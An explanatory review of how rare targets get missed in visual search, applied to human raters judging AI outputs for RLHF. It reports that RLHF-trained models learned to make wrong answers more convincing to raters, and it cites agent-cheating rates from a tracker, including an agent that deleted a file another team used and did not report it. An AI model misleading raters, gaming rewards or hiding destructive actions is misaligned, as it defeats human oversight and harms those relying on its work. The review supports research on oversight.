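# The low-prevalence effect and whether human raters miss more errors as AI models improve

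## Rating AI outputs as a search for rare errors

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare than when they are common. Psychologists have studied it mainly in visual search, where people look for a target among distractors. The best-known demonstration is a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, which used displays loosely modelled on X-rayed baggage. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that radiologists screening for cancer and airport staff checking baggage find a real target in well below 1% of cases, whereas laboratory tasks typically place one in half of the displays. They also report that lowering only this share in experiments has raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more.

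Developers pay raters to look for errors in an AI model's answers or programs and to approve or reject each output. As models improve, raters see fewer errors. If they respond as people do in search experiments, they will miss a growing share of the errors that remain. Developers might counter this by planting known errors among the outputs, so that raters see errors more often than the model makes them.

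### What a verdict does to the model

Developers use human verdicts to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The developer collects human judgements on a set of outputs and trains a second model, the reward model, to imitate them. The developer then adjusts the original model until the reward model scores its outputs highly. The reward model is used at this stage because asking a person to judge every training output would cost too much.

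The reward model reproduces the raters' mistakes. If raters regularly approve programs that crash on unusual inputs, such programs earn a high score and training makes them more common. The general problem is known as reward hacking, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as training that converges on unintended solutions with a high reward. Developers also use human verdicts to compare and advertise models, so approving a wrong output both reinforces the error in training and makes the model look better in evaluation than it is.

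Wen and colleagues measured the size of this effect using two small models of about seven billion parameters. Thirty-five people had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, and they could see the model's argument. Ten engineering and computing students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and they could run their own tests. People in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so Wen and colleagues imitated this in training by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

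After RLHF, the models were right barely more often, but people approved their outputs more often. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, people's approval of the wrong outputs rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for answers from models trained on a task-specific reward, from 46.7% to 70.2% for answers from models trained on a general reward, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. Many wrong programs now passed every test the raters wrote.

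This rise occurred because the errors had become more convincing. Rarity does not explain it, because errors were about as common after training as before. Reduced effort does not explain it either, since the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). A better model may therefore make errors that are both rarer and harder to spot, so a study of the effect of rarity has to hold the difficulty of the errors constant.

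### Targets, misses and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed treating the detection of inaccurate or unfair AI outputs as a problem of signal detection, the framework psychologists use to study search. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies this framework to monitoring AI systems in general, where the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong. The overseer can miss a cue because of a poor interface, too little time, or a lapse of attention.

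For a rater, the target is a wrong output. Prevalence, the share of items that contain the target, is then simply the model's error rate. Each verdict falls into one of four cells:

| | Rater rejects | Rater approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong** | Hit | Miss |
| **Output is correct** | False alarm | Correct approval |

The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that the rater approves, and the hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the rater rejects. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the rater rejects. Usage varies between the two literatures. Wen and colleagues count "correct" as the positive verdict, so their "false positive" is a miss in search research.

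### Ability and reluctance

Signal detection theory separates two possible causes of a high miss rate. The rater may be unable to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, or may suspect that an output is wrong but not act on the suspicion.

The theory assumes that evidence is noisy. Every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the rater, and wrong outputs arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap: some correct answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The rater has to settle on a level of suspicion above which to reject. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the rater's cut-off lies from the midpoint between them. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the standard formulas:

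d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, 16% gives about −1 and 2.3% gives about −2. A d′ of zero means the rater cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. A positive c means the rater is reluctant to flag outputs, and a negative c means the rater flags them readily. The formulas assume that the rater's suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for wrong and correct outputs, which is often not exactly true of real data.

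Suppose two raters judge the same outputs. Rater A rejects 84% of the wrong ones and 16% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2 and a c of 0. Rater B rejects 50% of the wrong ones and 2.3% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of 0 − (−2) = 2 and a c of −½ × (0 − 2) = 1. Their equal d′ means they are equally good at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. Rater B misses 50% of the errors, compared with Rater A's 16%, because Rater B wants more evidence before rejecting an output. For the same reason, Rater B rejects far fewer correct outputs.

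Overall accuracy hides the difference and can even reverse it. If one output in ten is wrong, 84% of Rater A's verdicts are right and about 93% of Rater B's are, because most outputs are correct and Rater B rarely marks those as wrong. A programme that ranked raters by their share of right verdicts would place Rater B above Rater A, even though Rater B misses half of the errors. Wixted warns against percent correct for this reason, using the example of a memory test in which two people have the same d′ of 2.0 but score 84% and 74%.

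The criterion also affects training. In the simplest arrangement, approval earns the model a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0. Under Rater A, a correct output earns 0.84 on average and a wrong one 0.16, a gap of 0.68, which equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Under Rater B, they earn about 0.98 and 0.50, a gap of 0.48. The pressure to avoid errors is therefore almost a third weaker under Rater B, even though Rater B can distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones just as well as Rater A.

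None of this applies directly to the other common form of feedback, in which a rater sees two outputs and picks the better one. Wixted points out that this kind of forced choice involves no criterion, since the observer just picks the item with the stronger signal. A growing reluctance to flag errors would therefore damage approve-or-reject ratings but have little effect on comparisons. A rater who stops reading too early would probably do worse at both.

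### Three ways to count the errors that get through

"Will raters approve more wrong outputs as models improve?" sounds like a single question, but it has at least three answers, depending on what one counts. Let Rater B judge 1,000 outputs from a model with an error rate of 10%:

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **Correct** | 21 | 879 | 900 |
| **Total** | 71 | 929 | 1,000 |

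The rater misses 50 of the 100 wrong outputs, a miss rate of 50%. The low-prevalence effect is a claim about this rate alone.

Wrong approvals are the errors that a rater misses. With an error rate of 0.10 and a miss rate of 0.50, there are 50 wrong approvals per 1,000 outputs (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.50). This count matters most to anyone worried about the total harm from bad outputs. It depends as much on the model's error rate as on the rater's miss rate, so it can fall while the miss rate rises.

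Of the 929 outputs Rater B approved, 50 (5.4%) are wrong. Someone who sees only the approved outputs needs this share to judge how far to trust them. Before rating, 10% of the outputs were wrong, so Rater B's approval cuts the risk by a little less than half. On the same 1,000 outputs, Rater A would miss 16% of the errors and approve 16 wrong outputs, which would be 2.1% of all Rater A's approvals, but would also reject 144 correct outputs.

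### How rare some faults have become

Current models differ greatly in how often they commit the faults that someone has counted. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, cheat on ordinary work. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

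OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, about one in 125. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal reports the highest rates for xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%. Comparing two versions of Anthropic's Claude comes closer to the situation of a rater whose model improves. Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, so for a person checking their logs, cheating would have dropped from one run in seven to about one in 24.

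These rates cover the range that psychologists have studied. Cheating is about as common in Grok 4.7's runs as targets are in a standard laboratory search. Caruso and colleagues found that most low-prevalence experiments used rates between 2% and 5%. The rate for Opus 5.5 falls within that range, and the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra falls below it. The measurements are rough (the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), and cheating on set tasks is only one kind of fault. A model that almost never cheats can still get many hard problems wrong, and someone rating its answers to those problems would see errors often.

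Whether raters miss a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve depends on how rarity affects observers, and there are four views of this. The first is that people demand more evidence before they report a rare target, so their criterion (c) rises while their sensitivity (d′) stays the same. The second is that observers get used to answering "nothing there" and then answer too fast or stop looking too soon. The third is that the reluctance to report targets depends on being told after each item whether the verdict was right, so raters, who seldom hear this, may keep their criterion or even start to count borderline outputs as wrong. The fourth is that raters check less because checking takes effort and finds fewer errors when the model is good, which may be a sensible response even if the miss rate goes up.

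## The case that observers demand more evidence when targets are rare

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and colleagues argue that rarity makes people more reluctant to report a target but no worse at recognising one. Wolfe's summary, quoted in Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware*, is that "if you don't find it often, you often don't find it". On their account, a baggage screener who has seen thousands of harmless bags can still tell a knife from an umbrella handle, but is more likely to treat an ambiguous shape as harmless.

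Someone who demands more evidence when targets are rare isn't necessarily careless. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* compares looking for lions in Minneapolis with looking for them on the Serengeti. A glimpse of light brown fur is a good reason to shout on the Serengeti but not in Minneapolis, where a sensible person spends little energy looking for lions. Under signal detection theory, observers should set a higher criterion for rarer targets when misses and false alarms are equally bad. Doing so becomes dangerous in jobs where a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

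### Misses rise while false alarms fall

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (*Nature*, 2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed untrained volunteers pictures of everyday objects scattered over a noisy background and asked whether a tool was among them. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The displays were otherwise of the same kind, so the tools were no harder to see when they were rare.

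To find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues counted false alarms as well as misses in their 2007 paper *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. Volunteers searched simulated X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, which appeared in 1–2% of the bags in some sessions and in half of them in others. When weapons were rare, the volunteers missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms.

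The fall in false alarms matters because a loss of ability would not produce it. If boredom had made the volunteers worse at telling weapons from harmless objects, they would have missed more weapons, but they would have had no reason to flag fewer harmless bags and might have flagged more. A person who demands more evidence misses more weapons and also flags fewer harmless bags, because the same cut-off applies to real knives and to umbrella handles that resemble knives. z(hit rate) and z(false-alarm rate) then fall together, and d′, the difference between them, stays the same.

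The shift was also hard to undo. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the team tried seven manipulations, including pairing two searchers and forcing people to answer more slowly, but detection rose only with brief periods in which targets were common and searchers got feedback.

A later experiment provides enough data to calculate the criterion. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information*, had 40 students look for a letter T among rotated Ls in displays of 24 letters. Each student did one block of trials at 10% prevalence, one at 50% and one at 90%. The hit and false-alarm rates below come from the trials that the students ended themselves. The last two columns are approximate because they apply the standard formulas to these group averages.

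| Prevalence | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.3% | 1.4% | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 67.2% | 10.3% | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 82.3% | 28.2% | 1.5 | −0.2 |

The students missed more than half of the targets at 10% prevalence, but their sensitivity (d′) was no lower than at 50%. Their willingness to report a T changed instead, from strong reluctance at 10% to slight eagerness at 90%.

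### How far to trust an unchanged d′

In that table, d′ even improves as targets become rare, which is odd if prevalence doesn't affect ability. The likely reason is that the formula assumes evidence varies equally for targets and non-targets. If it varies more for targets, the calculated d′ changes whenever the criterion does, even though the observer's ability stays the same.

Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested this directly. They kept the task the same and simply instructed 31 security officers to be more or less ready to report a prohibited item. When the officers became readier to report, their d′ fell. Earlier studies of prevalence had pointed to an alternative measure, written dₐ, with a slope of 0.6. It assumes that the spread of evidence for harmless bags is 0.6 times the spread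 for bags with a target:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + 0.6²)) × [z(hit rate) − 0.6 × z(false-alarm rate)]

For Peltier and Becker's averages, this gives 1.4 at 10% prevalence and 1.5 at both 50% and 90%. Observers' ability barely changed with prevalence, as Wolfe and Horowitz would expect.

The correction can also weaken the case that only the criterion changed. Raters A and B in the previous section had the same d′ of 2, but B was more reluctant to flag. On the alternative measure, A scores 1.9 and B scores 1.5. So if a study finds a large rise in the criterion and no change in d′, and targets vary more than non-targets, the observers have lost some ability that d′ doesn't show. An unchanged d′ is good evidence that the criterion explains most of the rise in misses, but weaker evidence that nothing else changed.

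### One threshold for the item and another for giving up

People also answer "nothing there" faster when targets are rare, and a criterion alone does not explain their speed. Haste may cause the misses, if people rush the frequent answer and rushed answers are more often wrong. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tested this by putting a target in 98% of simulated bags, which made "target present" the frequent answer. If haste with the frequent answer were the cause, people should have rushed to say "target present".

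When targets were common, false alarms went up, as a lower criterion would produce, but "present" answers came no faster than before. The rare "absent" answers became much slower. In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert raised and lowered prevalence in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" followed the wave, but sensitivity and the time people took to answer "present" did not.

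Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence sets two thresholds. In their model, the observer attends to one item at a time and gathers evidence about it. If the evidence passes the first threshold, the observer reports a target and stops searching. Otherwise, the observer dismisses the item and turns to another. If the search goes on without success until it reaches the second threshold, the quitting threshold, the observer answers "absent". When targets become rare, the observer demands more evidence about each item and also gives up sooner. Both changes reverse when targets become common, which is why "absent" answers took so long at 98% prevalence.

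Wolfe (2021) later built both thresholds into a general theory of search, *Guided Search 6.0*. In this theory, attention selects about 20 items a second, but recognising each one takes more than 150 milliseconds, so the observer examines several at once. Noisy evidence about each item accumulates until there is enough to classify it as a target or a distractor. A separate signal builds towards a quitting threshold, which ends the search when reached, and the observer adjusts this threshold based on how earlier searches turned out.

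With the first threshold, the observer misses the knife by looking at it and dismissing it, while with the second, the observer never looks at it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) explains that radiologists have long made a similar distinction. In "search" errors the eyes never land on the tumour, in "recognition" errors they rest on it for less than about half a second, and in "decision" errors the radiologist examines it at length but does not report it.

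A change in either threshold can lower hits and false alarms together, so that pattern in the luggage results doesn't show which one changed. But quitting early also lowers sensitivity, as an invented example shows. Suppose a bag contains 20 objects, and a screener who looks at every one recognises a weapon 90% of the time and mistakes any given harmless object for a weapon 1% of the time. Across whole bags, the screener has a hit rate of about 92%, a false-alarm rate of about 18% and a d′ of 2.3. If the screener instead stops after ten objects chosen at random, the hit rate drops to about 50%, the false-alarm rate to about 10%, because there are fewer harmless objects to mistake for weapons, and d′ to 1.3. Early quitting on this scale would have caused a clear loss of sensitivity, and Wolfe and Van Wert found none. A stricter demand for evidence about each item must therefore be much of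 the explanation.

### Looking at the target and dismissing it

Eye tracking offers a more direct test because it shows whether people looked at the targets they missed. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, had 16 people search for a T among Ls in 640 displays. The chance that a display contained a target alternated strictly between 95% and 5%. Half of the displays contained a target overall, but participants could learn when a target was likely.

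Participants took no longer to look at the target on low-prevalence displays, but they were less likely to report it once they had looked at it. This is a failure at the first threshold, and it appeared or disappeared from one display to the next depending on what the participant expected.

Recognition evidently depends on familiarity with a target's appearance as well as the expectation of seeing one. In one condition, the target had the same colour in every display, so the frequent targets kept participants practised at recognising the rare ones. In the other, the rare target had its own colour, which participants almost never saw, and the effect of prevalence on recognition was about twice as large. A theory about the criterion alone accounts only for the effect of expectation.

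Peltier and Becker found evidence for the quitting threshold, but also a fault in the model. Consistent with the threshold, students who could search for as long as they liked inspected on average 7 of the 24 letters at 10% prevalence, 10 at 50% and 13 at 90%. But in the model, anyone who gives up without finding a target answers "absent", so a false alarm can only happen when someone mistakes a distractor for a target. To test this, Peltier and Becker blanked the screen on some trials after only five eye fixations, when the students had inspected about three letters, and asked for an answer. When the display had no target, the students still answered "present" 6% of the time at 10% prevalence, 34% at 50% and 68% at 90%.

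A T and an L are easy to tell apart, and the students had seen about equally little in all three blocks, so few of those answers can have come from mistaking one letter for another. The students were guessing, and their guesses were close to the odds. At 90% prevalence, with 21 letters still unseen, the chance that one of them is the target is about 79% by Peltier and Becker's simple calculation (21 × 3.75%). In every block, the students guessed "present" slightly less often than this method would predict. Prevalence therefore affects the final answer in a third way, through what people assume about the part they have not examined. This counts against the strict form of the two-threshold model, but not against the broader claim that people report fewer targets when they expect fewer, because a reluctance to guess "present" is also a reluctance to flag.

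### The pooled evidence

Single experiments with a few dozen students could be misleading, but two meta-analyses have combined their results. The larger, by Caruso and colleagues, includes 62 comparisons between low prevalence (1–30%) and medium prevalence (40–60%) from 29 peer-reviewed publications. All were search experiments that provided enough data to calculate both d′ and c. The tasks ranged from letters and shapes to medical scans and simulated baggage.

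Caruso and colleagues express each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. They subtract the low-prevalence score from the medium-prevalence one, so a negative g for the criterion means that people were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. The pooled value is −1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46. This is very large for psychology. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person searching for rare targets is more reluctant than about 96% of people searching for common ones. (A g of −1.80 does not mean that c itself moved by 1.80, since g counts in units of the differences between people.)

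The pooled g for sensitivity is 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37, so it is not distinguishable from zero. Because the experiments differ, Caruso and colleagues also estimated the range in which a new experiment's result should fall. For the criterion, the range is −3.50 to −0.10, so observers should nearly always become more reluctant to report a target, but by a very uncertain amount. For sensitivity, the range is −0.66 to 0.92, so particular tasks could still show real losses or gains.

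The criterion also shifted more when the gap between the two prevalence levels was larger, by 0.054 in g for each percentage point. People seem to adjust to how rare targets are, rather than switch into a special state once targets count as rare. Shifts were larger when people were told after every trial whether they were right. Stimulus type, professional experience and time limits made no reliable difference, though there was too little data on simple shapes to judge.

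The true average is probably smaller than 1.80. Less precise studies reported larger shifts, a pattern that appears when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think it more likely that the studies differed in their tasks, and they point out that a few missing null results could hardly cancel so large an effect. That argument supports the direction of the effect more than its size. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the publications did not report enough data. However, when a study tested the same people at both levels but did not report how their scores correlated, they treated the scores as coming from different people, which makes g too small.

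The earlier meta-analysis, Horowitz's *Prevalence in visual search* (2017), covered 37 effects from 13 publications. It also found a shift in the criterion and not in sensitivity. But the shift was weaker in simulated baggage searches and stronger in searches for simple shapes, and Caruso and colleagues did not find these differences. They suggest the reason is statistical, because effects from the same publication tend to resemble one another, and counting them as independent exaggerates the evidence. Caruso and colleagues corrected for this, while Horowitz described no such correction. The two analyses also draw on partly different studies, since Caruso and colleagues could not obtain all of Horowitz's data. The later finding is more encouraging for anyone who wants to extend the result to a new kind of task, since the shift does not seem to depend much on what people are looking at.

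### Targets rarer than one in a hundred

Few of the experiments went below 1% prevalence, because at 0.1% a volunteer has to judge 1,000 displays to see one target. The meta-analysis included none that went below 1%. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2013) avoided this problem by using data from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game whose players had judged millions of bags. Of the 78 kinds of illegal item in the game, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

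The comparison is imperfect because the rare items were different objects from the common ones, and some may have been harder to recognise at any frequency. Players also saw other illegal items while the ultra-rare ones were absent, so the result concerns the rarity of one kind of target, not of targets overall.

Still, Mitroff and Biggs found that detection followed the logarithm of an item's frequency. On a logarithmic curve, a fall in frequency from 1% to 0.1% lowers detection as much as a fall from 10% to 1%. On the straight line that Caruso and colleagues fitted, the fall from 1% to 0.1% lowers detection only about a tenth as much as the larger fall. Their data come mostly from rates between 2% and 5%, so they don't show which relationship holds at very low rates.

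### What this predicts for raters

If raters behave like these observers, then as a model improves they will approve a larger share of its wrong outputs, even if the errors are no harder to spot, and reject a smaller share of its correct ones. The second prediction makes this explanation testable. If raters missed a larger share of errors but still rejected the same share of correct outputs, the cause would have to be something other than reluctance to reject outputs, such as more convincing errors.

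The size of the change depends on which curve holds, and the choice of curve matters most for the best models. Gray Swan's cheating rates were 14.1% for Claude Opus 5, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the relationship is linear, a rater who moved from the first model to the second would shift by about a further 0.5 in g, and moving from the second to the third would add less than 0.2. If it is logarithmic, the second move would cause the larger shift, because it makes cheating five times rarer, while the first makes it about three and a half times rarer.

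The number of wrong approvals would still fall as errors became rarer. With the miss rates from the 2005 experiment, 1,000 outputs would yield 35 wrong approvals at a 50% error rate, 16 at 10% and 3 at 1%. Between the first and last of these rates, errors fall by a factor of 50 but wrong approvals fall by a factor of only about 12, because raters miss a larger share of the errors.

Training suffers in a different way, because the reward gap between correct and wrong outputs (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate) narrows. In Peltier and Becker's data, this gap was 0.57 at 50% prevalence and 0.43 at 10%. If raters shifted as those students did, they would penalise each remaining error about a quarter less, at a time when the model had few errors left to learn from.

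Both thresholds have counterparts in rating. A rater checking a long proof or program has to judge each step and also decide when to stop checking and approve. A one-line answer leaves little to search, so only the first threshold should matter there. The alternating displays of Godwin and colleagues suggest that raters may also hold different criteria for different kinds of output. A rater who has learned that a model seldom gets arithmetic wrong but often invents references would then accept a doubtful sum but still challenge a doubtful reference, and the model's overall error rate would predict neither verdict well.

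## The case that misses come from answering too fast or stopping too soon

When targets are rare, people answer "nothing there" quickly, which could cause misses even if they don't require stronger evidence before reporting a target. They might press "absent" out of habit a moment before noticing the target, or stop searching before they reach the part of the display that contains it. These two errors need different remedies, because people can correct their answer only if they noticed the target.

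### Slips that people can correct

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that most of the extra misses are errors in responding. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and fruit, with up to 18 objects in a display. A tool appeared in 50% of the displays in one block of 200, 10% in another block of 200, and 2% in a block of 1,000. Participants received no feedback. Ten participants could press a key during the next display to reverse their previous answer, and the other ten could not.

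| Prevalence | Miss rate without the key | Miss rate with the key, first answers | Miss rate with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The key let people take back mistakes they had already noticed, and 94% of the corrections were of misses. It did not make people more careful, since the two groups' first answers were about equally bad. People without the key seem to have noticed some of their mistakes too. After missing a rare tool, they spent 161 milliseconds longer on the next display than on the one before the tool, although nobody had told them about the miss.

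Pressing "absent" by habit can look like a stricter criterion, because it increases misses and reduces mistaken "present" responses. For the group without the key, the standard formulas give a d′ of about 3.7 at both 50% and 2% prevalence, while c rises from about 0.6 to 1.4. These values are rough because each false-alarm rate rests on only six or seven false alarms. Wolfe and Horowitz attribute this pattern to a demand for more evidence, but a rise in c alone does not rule out slips.

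Fleck and Mitroff's data are too weak to support their conclusion that prevalence has no influence on errors when people can correct them. After corrections, the miss rate was still two and a half times as high at 2% prevalence as at 50%. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of ten people who each saw 20 rare tools could easily fail to detect a moderate effect.

Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with harder searches through simulated luggage, in which neither letting people correct their answers nor forcing them to slow down removed the effect. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* (2015) also reports that correction makes only a marginal difference when the task is difficult. Correction probably helped in Fleck and Mitroff's study because the tools lay apart from other objects on a white background, so a person could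 recognise one just after pressing the wrong key. Objects in X-rayed luggage overlap, so a screener may never recognise the knife and would not know to correct the answer.

Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried to slow people down by giving them "speeding tickets" for fast answers. Fleck and Mitroff had doubts about enforced slowing. They suggested that people might have waited before starting to search, or been distracted by keeping track of the time. The added time may also have been too short to overcome the habit of answering "absent".

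Slips should matter most in quick, easy tasks. Fleck and Mitroff's participants averaged less than three seconds per display, and airport screeners take three to five seconds per bag. Radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and Fleck and Mitroff did not expect slips to explain many missed tumours. The students in Wen and colleagues' study spent about nine minutes on each program, so few of their wrong approvals can have been slips. A rater clicking through one-line answers works much more like Fleck and Mitroff's participants.

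### Targets that people never look at

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 students as they searched 24 letters for a T or an O. Each target appeared in 10% of displays. The students missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at the target in 18% of the displays that had one, so in about 14% they looked at it and still answered "absent". Radiologists never look at the area around the cancer in more than a third of their misses, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*.

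Stopping too soon may not be the only reason the students overlooked targets. In another block, Becker and colleagues mixed in extra displays with targets, and the share of targets that the students never looked at fell from 18% to 12.5%, even though they inspected no more letters before answering "absent" (about 17 of the 24 in both blocks). The students had changed where they looked first. When most of the extra targets were Os, for instance, they looked first at the Qs, which resemble an O. A rater may therefore overlook an error by checking the wrong things as well as by checking too little, as when a reviewer runs only generic checks on a program. This result bears only indirectly on the low-prevalence effect, because Becker and colleagues compared blocks with and without the extra displays, not ordinary searches at high and low prevalence.

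People also miss rare targets when they have no chance to stop early. In *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015), Michael Hout and colleagues combined ordinary search with a passive task in which pictures flashed up one after another and participants answered at the end. One kind of target was common and another was rare, so participants were used to answering "present". They still missed a larger share of the rare kind, which neither early stopping nor a habit of pressing "absent" can explain.

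*Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) examines people who monitor a moving display continuously, with no separate trials to quit. It attributes the effect to a change in how strongly an item must resemble the target before it attracts attention. Becker and colleagues note that Rich and colleagues found the effect even in feature searches, where the target differs from everything else in one simple property and people have little need to inspect items one by one.

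### How people learn when to stop

Chun and Wolfe proposed the standard account, in which people adjust their quitting threshold after every trial. A correct "absent" answer makes them stop a little sooner next time, and learning that they missed a target makes them search longer. When targets are rare, most trials end in a correct "absent" answer, so searches get shorter. But the account relies on feedback about misses, which people outside the laboratory rarely get.

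Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, proposed that people without feedback learn when to stop searching from how long it usually takes to find a target. They had 38 students look for a tiny ring with a gap at the top among 24 rings. No display contained a target at first. In half of them, after either two or four seconds, the software waited for the student's next eye movement and put a target where the eyes landed, which the students did not notice. In the two-second block, the students gave up on empty displays about 0.65 seconds sooner than in the four-second block. The displays looked the same and targets were equally common in both blocks, so the students had learned from the quick finds to stop sooner.

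Raters might learn in the same way. If they usually find a model's errors in the opening lines of a proof, they may learn to stop reading too early to catch an error near the end. Better models could strengthen or weaken this habit. If the remaining errors take longer to find, raters who find them may learn to read for longer. But raters who catch only the obvious errors will keep learning that a short look is enough.

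### Looking without paying attention

A person can also spend plenty of time on a display without searching it. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 adults each complete 1,420 searches for a T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the participant had been thinking about the search or something else. When their minds had wandered, people were less accurate, and they took longer over displays with no target. In most of their analyses, the researchers could attribute most of the low-prevalence effect to mind wandering.

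If Dewis and colleagues are right that mind wandering causes misses, fast "absent" answers are a poor guide to where misses come from, because an inattentive person may be slow. But they recorded mind wandering and did not induce it, so they can't show that it caused the misses. Some participants may also have reported mind wandering because they had just realised that they missed a T. Dewis and colleagues withheld feedback to prevent this, but Fleck and Mitroff's participants slowed down after misses that nobody had pointed out, which suggests that people can notice their own misses without feedback.

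### Asking for the most suspicious item

In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* (2022), Taylor and colleagues removed the "absent" answer by asking people to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not the target was present. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, people given ordinary instructions showed a strong low-prevalence effect, while people using this "similarity search" showed no detectable effect on the same displays.

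So people could still find rare targets when they had a reason to keep looking and could not answer "nothing there". But similarity search removes both the option of giving up early and the need to decide whether the chosen item really is a target, so its success cannot show which of the two had caused the misses.

In *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*, Gillies and Kosovicheva separated finding a target from deciding whether it was one. Their participants clicked on the most T-like shape in a display and then said whether it was a true T. The yes-or-no answers showed the low-prevalence effect, as people were less likely to call a real T a T when real Ts were rare. The same happened with road videos, where participants clicked on the most hazardous place. They located the hazards equally well at either prevalence, but when hazards were rare they were less likely to say they would need to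 respond to one.

This supports the view that rarity makes people demand more evidence. The participants had found the hazard and pointed to it, so neither early stopping nor a failure to look can explain why they then dismissed it. A slip of the hand is also unlikely, since they answered after making a separate, deliberate choice.

### What each cause would mean for raters

These experiments used letters, luggage and road scenes, so applying them to people who rate AI outputs is a matter of inference.

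If raters miss errors because they answer too fast, a developer could let them undo recent verdicts or ask them to confirm each approval. When targets appeared in 2% of searches in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, letting participants correct their responses cut the miss rate from 27% to 10%. If 2% of a model's outputs were wrong, the same change would cut wrong approvals from about five to two per 1,000 outputs. This remedy is easy to apply to short answers, but it would do little about an error that the rater never understood.

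A second look has the same limit. *Errors in visual search* (2024) found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, but are more likely to miss the same hard-to-see targets again. If a rater missed 30% of errors at random, a second independent check would reduce that to 9%, but if the rater missed the same errors every time, the rate would stay at 30%. Since Wen and colleagues found that training can make errors more convincing, a second look at a strong model's output may catch fewer errors than it would if misses were random.

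Enforced slowing, such as a minimum reading time, has a poor record as a remedy for stopping too soon. The related remedies that Becker and colleagues review did no better. Showing people which parts of the display they had not looked at did not make their searches more thorough. Splitting a display into two halves shown one after the other did not reduce the low-prevalence effect, and video recording improved detection overall but did not reduce it either. A rater who has to keep a page open for two minutes can spend that time thinking about something else.

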